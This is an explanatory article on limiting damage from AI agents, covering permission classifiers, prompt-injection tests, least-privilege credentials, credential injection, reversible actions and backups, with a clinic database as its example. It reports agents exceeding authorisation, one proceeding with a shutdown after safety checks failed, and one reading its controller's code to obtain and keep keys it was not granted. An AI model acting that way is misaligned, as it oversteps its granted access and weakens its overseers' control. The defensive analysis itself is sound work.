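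The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't fall. This is the most direct evidence that seeing many prompts makes people worse at reviewing them.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad approval couldn't harm them, and they might have read less carefully than a programmer whose own photographs or customer database were at risk. But they knew about the evaluation, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in these sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false alarm rate from March makes it unlikely that the classifier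 did this, but that rate comes from different data.

The gap of 75 percentage points is too large for these weaknesses to fully explain. It supports the claim that the classifier catches obvious dangers better than people who click through prompts in a test, but it doesn't show how the classifier compares with someone who carefully reviews a few important actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

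### Flagged sessions and outside tests

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety system had flagged these sessions, and the account owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated each session for severity of harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the harmful action. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Harm counted as serious if it was rated at least 7 out of 10. Deleting rows from a production database is one example.

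These percentages describe flagged sessions only:

share = flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm ÷ all flagged sessions

If the system flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode share would fall even if the mode prevented nothing. Users also chose their own mode, and those who followed Anthropic's advice would have used manual approval for production systems, where mistakes do more harm. The result fits the tester study but is weaker evidence that auto mode causes the difference.

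Two outside companies tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of all the attacks, down from 12%. Among the attacks Apollo had kept secret, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

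Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 42 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even in bypass mode, so the Claude results are almost no evidence of how well the classifier works. For GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access, so the restricted mode clearly helped. The test left out both companies' browser protections, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

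### An independent test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April, soon after its launch, using 128 requests written for the study that made the user's aim clear but not its limits. The requests covered four kinds of maintenance work: cancelling computing jobs, deleting old stored files, deleting old code branches, and restarting services. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many things the action could affect, and how much was at stake.

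For each request, the researchers listed in advance what the agent was allowed to change and what it had to leave alone. The two were often similar. In one task, the agent could cancel `job-prod-4812-a` but had to leave `job-prod-4812-s` running. The clinic had a similar problem with Maria and Martin Keller.

The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, took 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode let 115 of those 142 (81%) through. The counts below follow from the paper's totals and percentages.

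| | Unauthorised actions | Of these, let through | Authorised actions | Of these, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped the classifier | 51 | 51 | 42 | 0 |
| Went to the classifier | 91 | 64 | 69 | 22 |
| Total | 142 | 115 | 111 | 22 |

The 93 actions that skipped the classifier were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode treats as safe. Anthropic reasons that programmers can review such edits with version control such as git. But in the test, the folder also held files that recorded the state of running jobs and stored data. When the expected command wasn't available, the agent often edited these files directly. Ji and colleagues stress that it was using the tool at hand, not trying to avoid the check.

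This gap explains 51 of the 115 misses, but the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did review. It blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones, so making it stricter would have stopped more legitimate work.

The classifier seemed worse at detecting a single wrong target than a broad command. Auto mode missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions in tasks with one named target and 77.6% in those with a wide selection. This is weak evidence, because the confidence intervals overlap, although the paper states otherwise, and the mix of tasks also differed. If the difference is real, it is a problem for the clinic, where a typical mistake would be deleting one wrong row.

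The study used one agent model, invented systems, simulated commands and one run per request. Another Claude model judged which actions were authorised, and its verdicts agreed with a human's in 44 of 50 checked cases. These limitations don't affect the finding that project edits skip the classifier, because they do so by design. But the 81% figure applies only to this set of requests and would be a poor estimate for everyday programming.

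### How 89% and 19% can both be right

The classifier caught 89% of the planted commands in Anthropic's study, and auto mode caught 19% of the unauthorised actions in Ji and colleagues' April test. Anyone reading Anthropic's commands could see they were dangerous, but most of the actions in the April test would have been fine if aimed at a neighbouring target. To catch those, a reviewer has to know which target the user meant. The classifier doesn't receive the lookup results that might reveal this, which protects it from planted text but makes such mistakes harder to detect.

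A user's actual protection depends on the mix of the two kinds:

catch rate = share of obvious cases × 0.89 + share of ambiguous cases × 0.19

If half of the dangerous actions were obvious and half were ambiguous, the rate would be 54%. This figure is only an illustration, because the two tests used different versions of auto mode. The April test also had no human reviewers. People who missed 86% of the obvious dangers might have done just as badly with the ambiguous ones, or a user who knew which jobs were hers might have done much better.

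Anthropic changed the classifier between the tests and has kept changing it since. The original version used Sonnet 4.6, and the current one runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. It has rules about which data may go where, and it receives more facts about the project. For example, before running a command that might discard unsaved changes, Claude Code checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier. The three reports of lost git changes in spring 2026 involved such commands.

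The classifier's current rules also block the deletion of many resources that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. That should catch some of the 64 unauthorised actions that the April version reviewed and allowed, though only a new test could show how many. Most edits in the project folder still skip the classifier, so the other 51 would probably get through today.

### Ten dangerous actions

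An 89% catch rate is less reassuring when an agent works for months. Suppose it attempts ten dangerous actions, and the classifier has an 89% chance of catching each one, independently of the others:

chance that at least one gets through = 1 − 0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.69

So the chance that at least one passes is about 69%. To lower that chance to 10%, the classifier would have to catch about 99% of such actions.

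The assumption of independence is doubtful. If the agent has misunderstood which table it is working on, all ten deletions may contain the same mistake, and the classifier may overlook it every time. In the extreme case, the classifier catches either all ten or none. The chance that at least one gets through is then only 11%, but that is also the chance that all ten do.

The tester study also suggests that some commands are harder to recognise than others. Testers caught 14.6% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. A user whose work produces many of the harder commands will have a catch rate below 89%.

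After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and chooses another way to continue. The new approach may be safer, as Anthropic intends, or it may also be harmful. Repeated refusals bring in the user, which reduces further attempts.

If each of the 10 dangerous actions has an 11% chance of passing, an average of about 1.1 (10 × 0.11) will get through, whether or not the outcomes are independent. The clinic should therefore expect some mistakes to pass even a good reviewer and limit the damage each can do, for example by giving the agent a credential that can't delete the whole table.

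### What the reviewer can know

Approval works best when the danger is visible in the action itself. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The destination alone showed that this would disclose internal data, and auto mode blocked it. In another case, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and delete others, which would have ended training jobs that were still running. The size of the command revealed the danger. Anthropic chose these examples, so they show what the classifier can do but not how often it succeeds.

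A reviewer can judge fairly well whether a message would breach confidentiality by looking at its recipient and contents. For example, a receptionist who sees tomorrow's appointment list addressed to a stranger knows enough to refuse it.

For integrity, the prompt shows the change the agent proposes but seldom whether there is a good reason for it. A receptionist who sees "Delete row 212?" has little to judge by. She could look up the row and search the inbox for the email, but then she would be repeating the agent's work.

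The clinic's program could put the evidence in the prompt, copying it directly from the table and the inbox so that the model can't alter it:

Delete: Martin Keller, Thursday 11:00, urology. Reason: email from Maria Keller, received Monday 8:12.

The receptionist could now see at a glance that the names don't match, but an automatic check of the patient number would have blocked this deletion without asking her. The program could list the changes that pass such checks for her to review together at the end of the morning. People reject plans much more often than single actions, so there is some hope that she would read the list, but none of these studies tested such a list.

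Even a clear prompt can't show that its evidence is false. If a forger has taken over Maria's email account, the prompt still shows her correct name, appointment and address. If Maria's cancellation was genuine but she later withdrew it by phone, the prompt wouldn't show that either. The receptionist would refuse only if she remembered the call, and a classifier would have no record of it.

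## Narrow credentials and changes that can be undone

The receptionist will sometimes approve a wrong deletion. How much the clinic then loses depends on what the agent's credential lets it delete and whether anyone can restore the data.

### Why the limit belongs at the database

A sandbox can detect that the agent is contacting the appointment database, and a classifier can inspect the command the agent sends, but neither can determine how many appointments `delete rows where day = Thursday` will remove. The database can, because it has to find the matching rows before it deletes them. It also receives every request for the data, whether from the agent's own tool, a script the agent wrote, or another computer with a copied key.

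Guarding each of these routes separately is hard. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Microsoft engineers Mehta and Agarwal (2026) report that they blocked an action in one of their agent's tools, but the agent could still take that action through another channel that skipped the check.

The database also has the only reliable record of what a request did. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a service carries out a change but its reply gets lost. They ran each task with and without this fault. The agents completed 83.5% of the tasks without the fault, but recovered from it in only 46.7% of the tasks they could otherwise do. Agents that simply tried again repeated the action, for example by charging a customer twice, in 53.3% of their trials.

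A service can prevent such repeats if each request carries an *idempotency key*, a code that stays the same when the agent retries. Agents that sent these keys always recovered and never repeated an action on the three services that recognised them, but they repeated the action every time on five services without any protection against repeats. Keeping a log on the agent's side barely helped, because the log couldn't show whether the lost request had gone through. The main test used two small Llama models, but Sah and colleagues found that commercial models had the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault.

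The database still can't determine whether Maria asked to cancel. It can only limit what happens if she didn't.

### Credentials that fit one task

If the clinic's agent logs in with the receptionist's account, it can do everything she can, including emptying the appointments table. Under *least privilege*, the agent gets its own account with only the permissions its current task needs. It needs no access to appointments to answer emails about opening hours. To handle cancellations, it needs to look up appointments and cancel single ones, but never to empty the table.

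The permission can also expire. If the clinic issues a new key each morning and the key stops working at noon, a copy that someone finds in an old file is useless. But even a key that is valid for only an hour gives an agent plenty of time to make a mistake, as when PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds.

Separate accounts for test and live systems protect against a different mistake, in which the agent confuses the two databases' addresses. If it tries to empty a test table but connects to the live database, the login fails because its test account doesn't exist there. This works only if the agent can't also find the live key, so the clinic shouldn't keep both keys in the same folder.

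Salomon and colleagues recommend separate accounts for each environment and *just-in-time elevation*, in which an agent with read-only access receives extra permission for a limited time when a task needs it. They also say the company should test these restrictions by attempting a forbidden change from every affected computer. At the clinic, someone would log in as the agent and try to delete a dummy appointment. If the deletion succeeds, the account has more permissions than the clinic thought.

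### A ceiling below the user's own rights

Many agents work under the account of the person who started them. A clinic's manager may have the right to delete the appointment table, but an agent that counts missed appointments for her doesn't need that right. She couldn't do her own work if the clinic removed it from her account, so the clinic needs a limit that applies only while an agent is acting for her.

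The database company Snowflake made such a limit generally available in September 2026, under the name *restricted session scope*. An administrator can set a scope for every agent session or for one user's agents, and a user can add a stricter one. According to Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents*, the agent may then do only what all of them permit:

agent's rights = user's rights ∩ administrator's scope ∩ user's own scope

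A scope can only take rights away, so even a badly written one can't give an agent more rights than its user has. According to Snowflake's *CREATE RESTRICTED SESSION SCOPE*, nobody can change a scope for a session already using it. The agent can't loosen its own limits, but an administrator can't tighten the limits on that session either.

In Snowflake's example, agents may read data throughout the account but write only to one database, `AGENT_SANDBOX`. The scope also bars them from administrator roles and from a role that unmasks personal data. An agent that tries to delete a live table gets an error, however it words the command. The scope protects confidentiality less, because the agent can still read everything its user can read except the masked data. It could also break the Bell–LaPadula write rule by copying a sensitive table into `AGENT_SANDBOX`, where more people may have access.

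The ceiling applies only when Snowflake recognises an agent, either one of its own or an outside agent whose connection identifies it as one. The consulting company Classmethod points out that the scope has no effect in other sessions, such as those of dbt, a program that runs stored database scripts. A strict scope on the agent would therefore not prevent delayed damage like that from the clinic's clean-up script, because the receptionist runs it herself.

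### What Microsoft changed after its agent's mistakes

Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in systems that customers run in Microsoft's cloud (SRE stands for *site reliability engineering*). Mehta and Agarwal describe four failures from its development, none of which involved an attacker.

In one of them, the agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent should have stopped, but it remembered a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe, and it went ahead. It had not stolen or leaked anything. The engineers call this "Right authority, wrong action", meaning that the agent was allowed to shut down machines but should not have done so here.

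Mehta and Agarwal now let their agent read production systems without asking, but it needs a person's approval for every change and can't delete anything. They find this safe but crude, because restarting a spare test machine needs the same approval as restarting one that customers depend on. They are building a separate guard that assesses the operation, its target, and whether the evidence for it is complete and current. It would probably have sent the shutdown to a person, since two checks were missing. They call the guard the least settled part of their design.

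Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes how customers limit an agent's access. A new agent has no permissions until the customer assigns it a *resource group*, such as the servers behind one application. At the "Reader" level it can inspect these resources, and at the "Privileged" level it can also change them. These controls are fairly coarse. Even a Reader agent can close alerts, and a customer can remove the agent's access to a whole group but not individual permissions within it.

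An administrator can also lend the agent their own rights for one operation. The agent requests them, the administrator approves, and the agent returns to its own account afterwards. This avoids giving the agent standing permission for rare tasks, but it is only as safe as the administrator's review of each request, and people who see many permission prompts stop reading them.

Microsoft and Snowflake sell the products they describe. Both explain clearly how their controls work, but neither reports how many harmful actions they stopped or how much useful work the controls blocked. Microsoft's account is more informative because it includes the company's own failures.

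### Keys that the agent never sees

In another of Microsoft's failures, the agent's temporary GitHub key expired. The agent read the source code of the program that controlled it, worked out how that program obtained keys, and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new keys for later use, although Microsoft had meant to decide what access the agent received.

*Credential injection* keeps the key out of the agent's environment. NVIDIA also recommends it in its guidance on sandboxes. In Microsoft's version, a request works like this:

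1. Stand-in. A tool in the sandbox asks for a key and receives a *handle*, a code that is worthless anywhere else.
2. Request. The tool sends its request with the handle.
3. Check. A proxy outside the sandbox checks that the handle belongs to the current tool call, that nobody has used it before, and that the destination and operation are the approved ones.
4. Injection. The proxy replaces the handle with a real, short-lived key and forwards the request.

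If the agent holds no key, an attacker who takes it over can't steal one. An egress allowlist alone wouldn't stop an attacker from stealing a key, because the attacker could send it to an address the agent needs, such as GitHub.

Injection keeps the key confidential, but the agent can still use the key's authority. If the clinic's agent asks to delete Martin's row, the proxy adds the database key, and the database deletes the row. Microsoft's proxy also checks the destination and the operation, which limits damage. A simpler proxy might add the key to every request for a permitted address. With a proxy like that in front of Railway, PocketOS's agent could have deleted the volume without first finding a token.

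The proxy also can't protect secrets that arrive as ordinary data, such as a password left in a log. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets from tool results before the model reads them, but it can remove only the ones it recognises.

### The Clark–Wilson model

A database account usually has permission to read, add, change or delete rows. These permissions are too broad for a clinic that wants its agent to cancel an appointment only when the patient has asked.

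In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney proposed a model of data integrity for businesses. They argued that earlier work on data security had favoured confidentiality because the military needed it. American government and industry specialists met later that year to discuss the proposal. NIST's report on the meeting, *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, lists three parts of the policy: well-formed transactions, separation of duties and an audit trail.

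A *well-formed transaction* changes data only through a procedure that keeps them consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a clerk who records a payment in one account has to record a matching entry in another. The clerk can't simply overwrite the balance. Permissions in this model connect three things:

permit the change only if (user, procedure, data) ∈ permitted combinations

*Separation of duties* divides a sensitive task between people, so that the employee who orders goods doesn't also approve the payment. It also bars whoever certifies that a procedure is correct from running it. The *audit trail* records enough about each change for someone to reconstruct it later.

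Clark and Wilson's model suits the clinic better than Biba's strict rule, which would forbid a trusted agent to read patients' emails. Their model allows unreliable data in, but a procedure must check the data and either turn them into a valid entry or reject them.

### Cancelling one appointment

With direct access to the database, the clinic's agent might send this command:

`delete from appointments where name = 'Keller' and day = 'Thursday'`

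It removes both Maria's and Martin's appointments. The database has no reason to refuse, because the command is valid and the account may delete rows. Under Clark and Wilson's approach, the agent can't send such a command. It can only call a procedure:

`cancel_appointment(patient 4471, row 212, version 7, email 88)`

Ordinary code in the clinic's booking service then does the following:

1. It checks that row 212 belongs to patient 4471, and that email 88 came from the address in that patient's file.
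2. It checks that the row is still at version 7 and that the appointment is in the future.
3. It marks the appointment as cancelled but keeps the row.
4. It holds the slot until the next morning before offering it to anyone else.
5. It records the patient, the email and the time in a log that the agent can't edit.

If the agent picks Martin's row, the procedure rejects the request because the patient number doesn't match. If the agent supplies Martin's number as well, the procedure still rejects it, because the email came from Maria's address. An agent that has misunderstood its task could call the procedure 200 times, so the clinic might also allow only 20 cancellations a day without the receptionist's consent.

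The procedure can still accept a mistaken cancellation. If Maria only asks whether a later time is free and the agent reads this as a request to cancel, her email still comes from the right address and concerns the right appointment, so the cancellation goes through. But she receives a confirmation and can object before anyone else takes the slot. This also helps if a forger wrote from her account, as long as Maria sees the confirmation before the forger deletes it.

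The duties have to stay separate for this to work. Only the receptionist may permanently remove a row, and the agent may not edit the procedure. If a programming agent helps maintain the booking service, a person should review its changes before they reach the live system. Otherwise the agent could remove the check meant to restrain it.

The drawback is that somebody has to write a procedure for every kind of change. Moving an appointment needs its own procedure, and so does handling a request from a parent. An instruction like "Tidy up the calendar" has no obvious procedure, so the agent would have to break it into permitted changes or leave it to the receptionist.

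### Working on a copy first

The procedure's hold on the slot is a form of *delayed deletion*. The service records the request at once but removes the data later, so people have time to notice a mistake. A *version history* keeps the earlier values of every row, so the clinic can reverse one wrong edit without changing the rest. Restoring everything to an earlier state is riskier because it can also discard good changes that other people have made since. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) raises this problem about restoring whole filesystems.

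Another approach lets the agent work on a copy and applies its changes only after a check. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this for a whole task. File changes go into a temporary copy, which the agent sees as if it were the original, and outgoing messages wait in an outbox. When the task is finished, Cordon checks all the changes and messages together, including which earlier data influenced them. It then either applies the changes and sends the messages, or discards them all.

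Chen and colleagues ran 45 tasks that each led to a harmful result, such as sending out a secret or deleting many files. An unprotected agent caused the harm in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The team built the tasks around the kinds of harm that Cordon's rules address, so the perfect score is good evidence that the rules work as designed but little evidence of how they handle unforeseen mistakes. For example, Cordon blocked mass deletions because the number of files exceeded a set limit, but deleting Martin's single row would stay below any such limit.

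They also compared ways of cleaning up after a failed step. Five prepared failures gave 15 trials for each method:

| Method | Differences left in the files (median) | Trials in which the task could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 0 | 15 |
| `git restore` or `git reset` | 73 | 0 |
| `git reset` followed by `git clean` | 0 | 12 |

The simpler git commands restore only files that git tracks, so any other files the agent had created remained. Adding `git clean` removed those files but didn't restore changed file permissions. A programmer who relies on git to undo an agent's work may therefore recover the code but not the project's working state.

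Cordon raised the average task time from 26 seconds to 31, including the wait for approval, when every request was approved. On parts of two standard benchmarks without harmful tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. Cordon can't undo changes made through tools whose effects it can't observe, or recall a message it has already released.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats actions differently depending on whether they can be reversed. In its example, an agent booking a holiday can reserve a flight and a hotel immediately because it can cancel both if a later step fails, although the hotel may charge a fee. The agent can't take back the confirmation email, so Atomix holds the email until the bookings are settled.

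In one test, the team made 30% of the agent's tool calls go wrong. With Atomix, the agent finished 57% of its tasks without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes, while six other methods managed between 0 and 7%. Replaying the task from a saved checkpoint achieved 53%, a difference of one task in 30. The result was clearer for emails, where Atomix sent all 500 valid ones and none of the 500 invalid ones. This depends on a programmer having correctly marked sending as irreversible. If the clinic wrongly marked "send reminder" as reversible, Atomix would send the reminder at once.

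Someone also has to specify how to reverse each reversible action. An earlier system, SagaLLM, lets a language model find the reversing step and the details it needs, but *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that the model may invent these. An agent that cancelled the wrong appointment could then rebook it at the wrong time. It is safer to write the reversing step in ordinary code when adding the tool.

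### Backups that the agent can't delete

The clinic needs backups in case the agent's changes get past every earlier check. The agent's credential must not permit deleting or overwriting the backups, or shortening how long the clinic keeps them. At PocketOS, the command that removed the database also removed the backups the company could see. Jarmak advises keeping the means of recovery where a failure can't reach them. She adds that a company can test its recovery successfully and still overlook that the recovery depends on a credential that a thief could use to destroy the backup.

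The clinic's database could send its copies to a storage account at another company, using a key that can add copies but not remove them. A person would keep the key for deleting old copies, and that key would never be on the computer where the agent runs.

How much the clinic loses depends on the age of the newest good copy:

changes lost = changes per hour × working hours since the last good copy

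Suppose the staff and the agent make 40 changes to the table in an eight-hour day, or five an hour. The agent empties the table at 3.59 pm, and somebody notices immediately.

| Newest good backup | Working hours since then | Changes lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 pm the same day | about 1 | about 5 |
| three months ago | 520 (65 days of 8 hours) | 2,600 |

The receptionist can probably reconstruct five changes from the last hour's emails and her memory of the phone calls, but not 2,600. The old backup would also be less useful than its size suggests. If most patients book a few weeks ahead, nearly all its appointments have already taken place, and it contains almost none of next week's.

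Making backups more often reduces the loss but doesn't guarantee that they work. The clinic should occasionally restore one to an empty database and compare it with the live table. It should also time the restore, because patients keep arriving while the receptionist waits for the schedule.

### No backup for a secret

Suppose the agent emails next week's appointment list to a stranger and then deletes the table. The clinic restores the table from the 3 pm backup and loses only the few changes made since. But the stranger still has the list. The clinic can ask him to delete it, but it can't check whether he did or whether he has already passed it on.

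Mehta and Agarwal saw this happen with a password. Their agent found it in a customer's code, quoted it in a report, and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. The note didn't remove these copies, which were in places where nobody would think to look for a password. The owner of a leaked password can at least make it useless by replacing it, but Maria can't replace her diagnosis.

A clinic with good backups can therefore let the agent make some changes without asking and correct the mistakes later. It can't take the same approach to sending out patients' data, where the protection has to work before the message leaves.

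Snowflake offers a ready-made read-only scope for agents, and many of its early customers started with it. If the clinic used a scope like this, its agent couldn't delete Martin's appointment, but it could still read his record and mention the urologist in a reply to Maria, or include the diagnosis in a web search. To prevent such leaks, the clinic also has to restrict which records the agent can read and where it can send text.

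Keeping changes reversible can make confidentiality worse. Every backup is another copy that someone might steal, and a cancelled appointment that stays in the table still shows which doctor the patient was going to see. The clinic should encrypt its backups and prevent the agent from reading or deleting them. It also needs to set a date for permanently deleting old records.

### Actions that nobody can take back

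Restoring a table can't undo changes outside the clinic's computers. If the agent emails 40 patients that Friday's appointments are cancelled, the clinic can restore the appointments in minutes and send a correction. But some patients will have made other plans by then, and others will read only the first email. Holding outgoing emails for ten minutes would help if someone notices the mistake before they are sent.

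*Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey, notes that payments and sent messages often can't literally be undone, because they take effect in systems the agent doesn't own. A refund is a new payment that may arrive days later, and the customer may have paid overdraft fees in the meantime. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey covers offer any way to reverse changes, even within the agent's own data.

Circumstances may also have changed by the time the clinic restores something. If the receptionist restores Martin's row after another patient has taken his slot, the data are complete again, but the table shows two patients at eleven and one of them has to come another day.

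Backups are least helpful when nobody notices the damage. Suppose the agent regroups the schedule on 1 October and gives 30 appointments the wrong time. The clinic keeps hourly backups for a week. On 12 October, the first affected patient arrives at the wrong time, and by then every backup contains the error. A clean copy survives only under this condition:

time until someone notices < time the clinic keeps its copies

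The clinic can improve its chances cheaply by also keeping one backup from each week for three months and one from each month for a year. The copy from late September would still show the correct times. Restoring it would erase every booking made since, so the receptionist has to compare it with the current table and decide whether each difference is an error or a change a patient asked for. A version history that records who made each change would let her pick out the agent's edits from 1 October. Without one, she may have to phone the patients.
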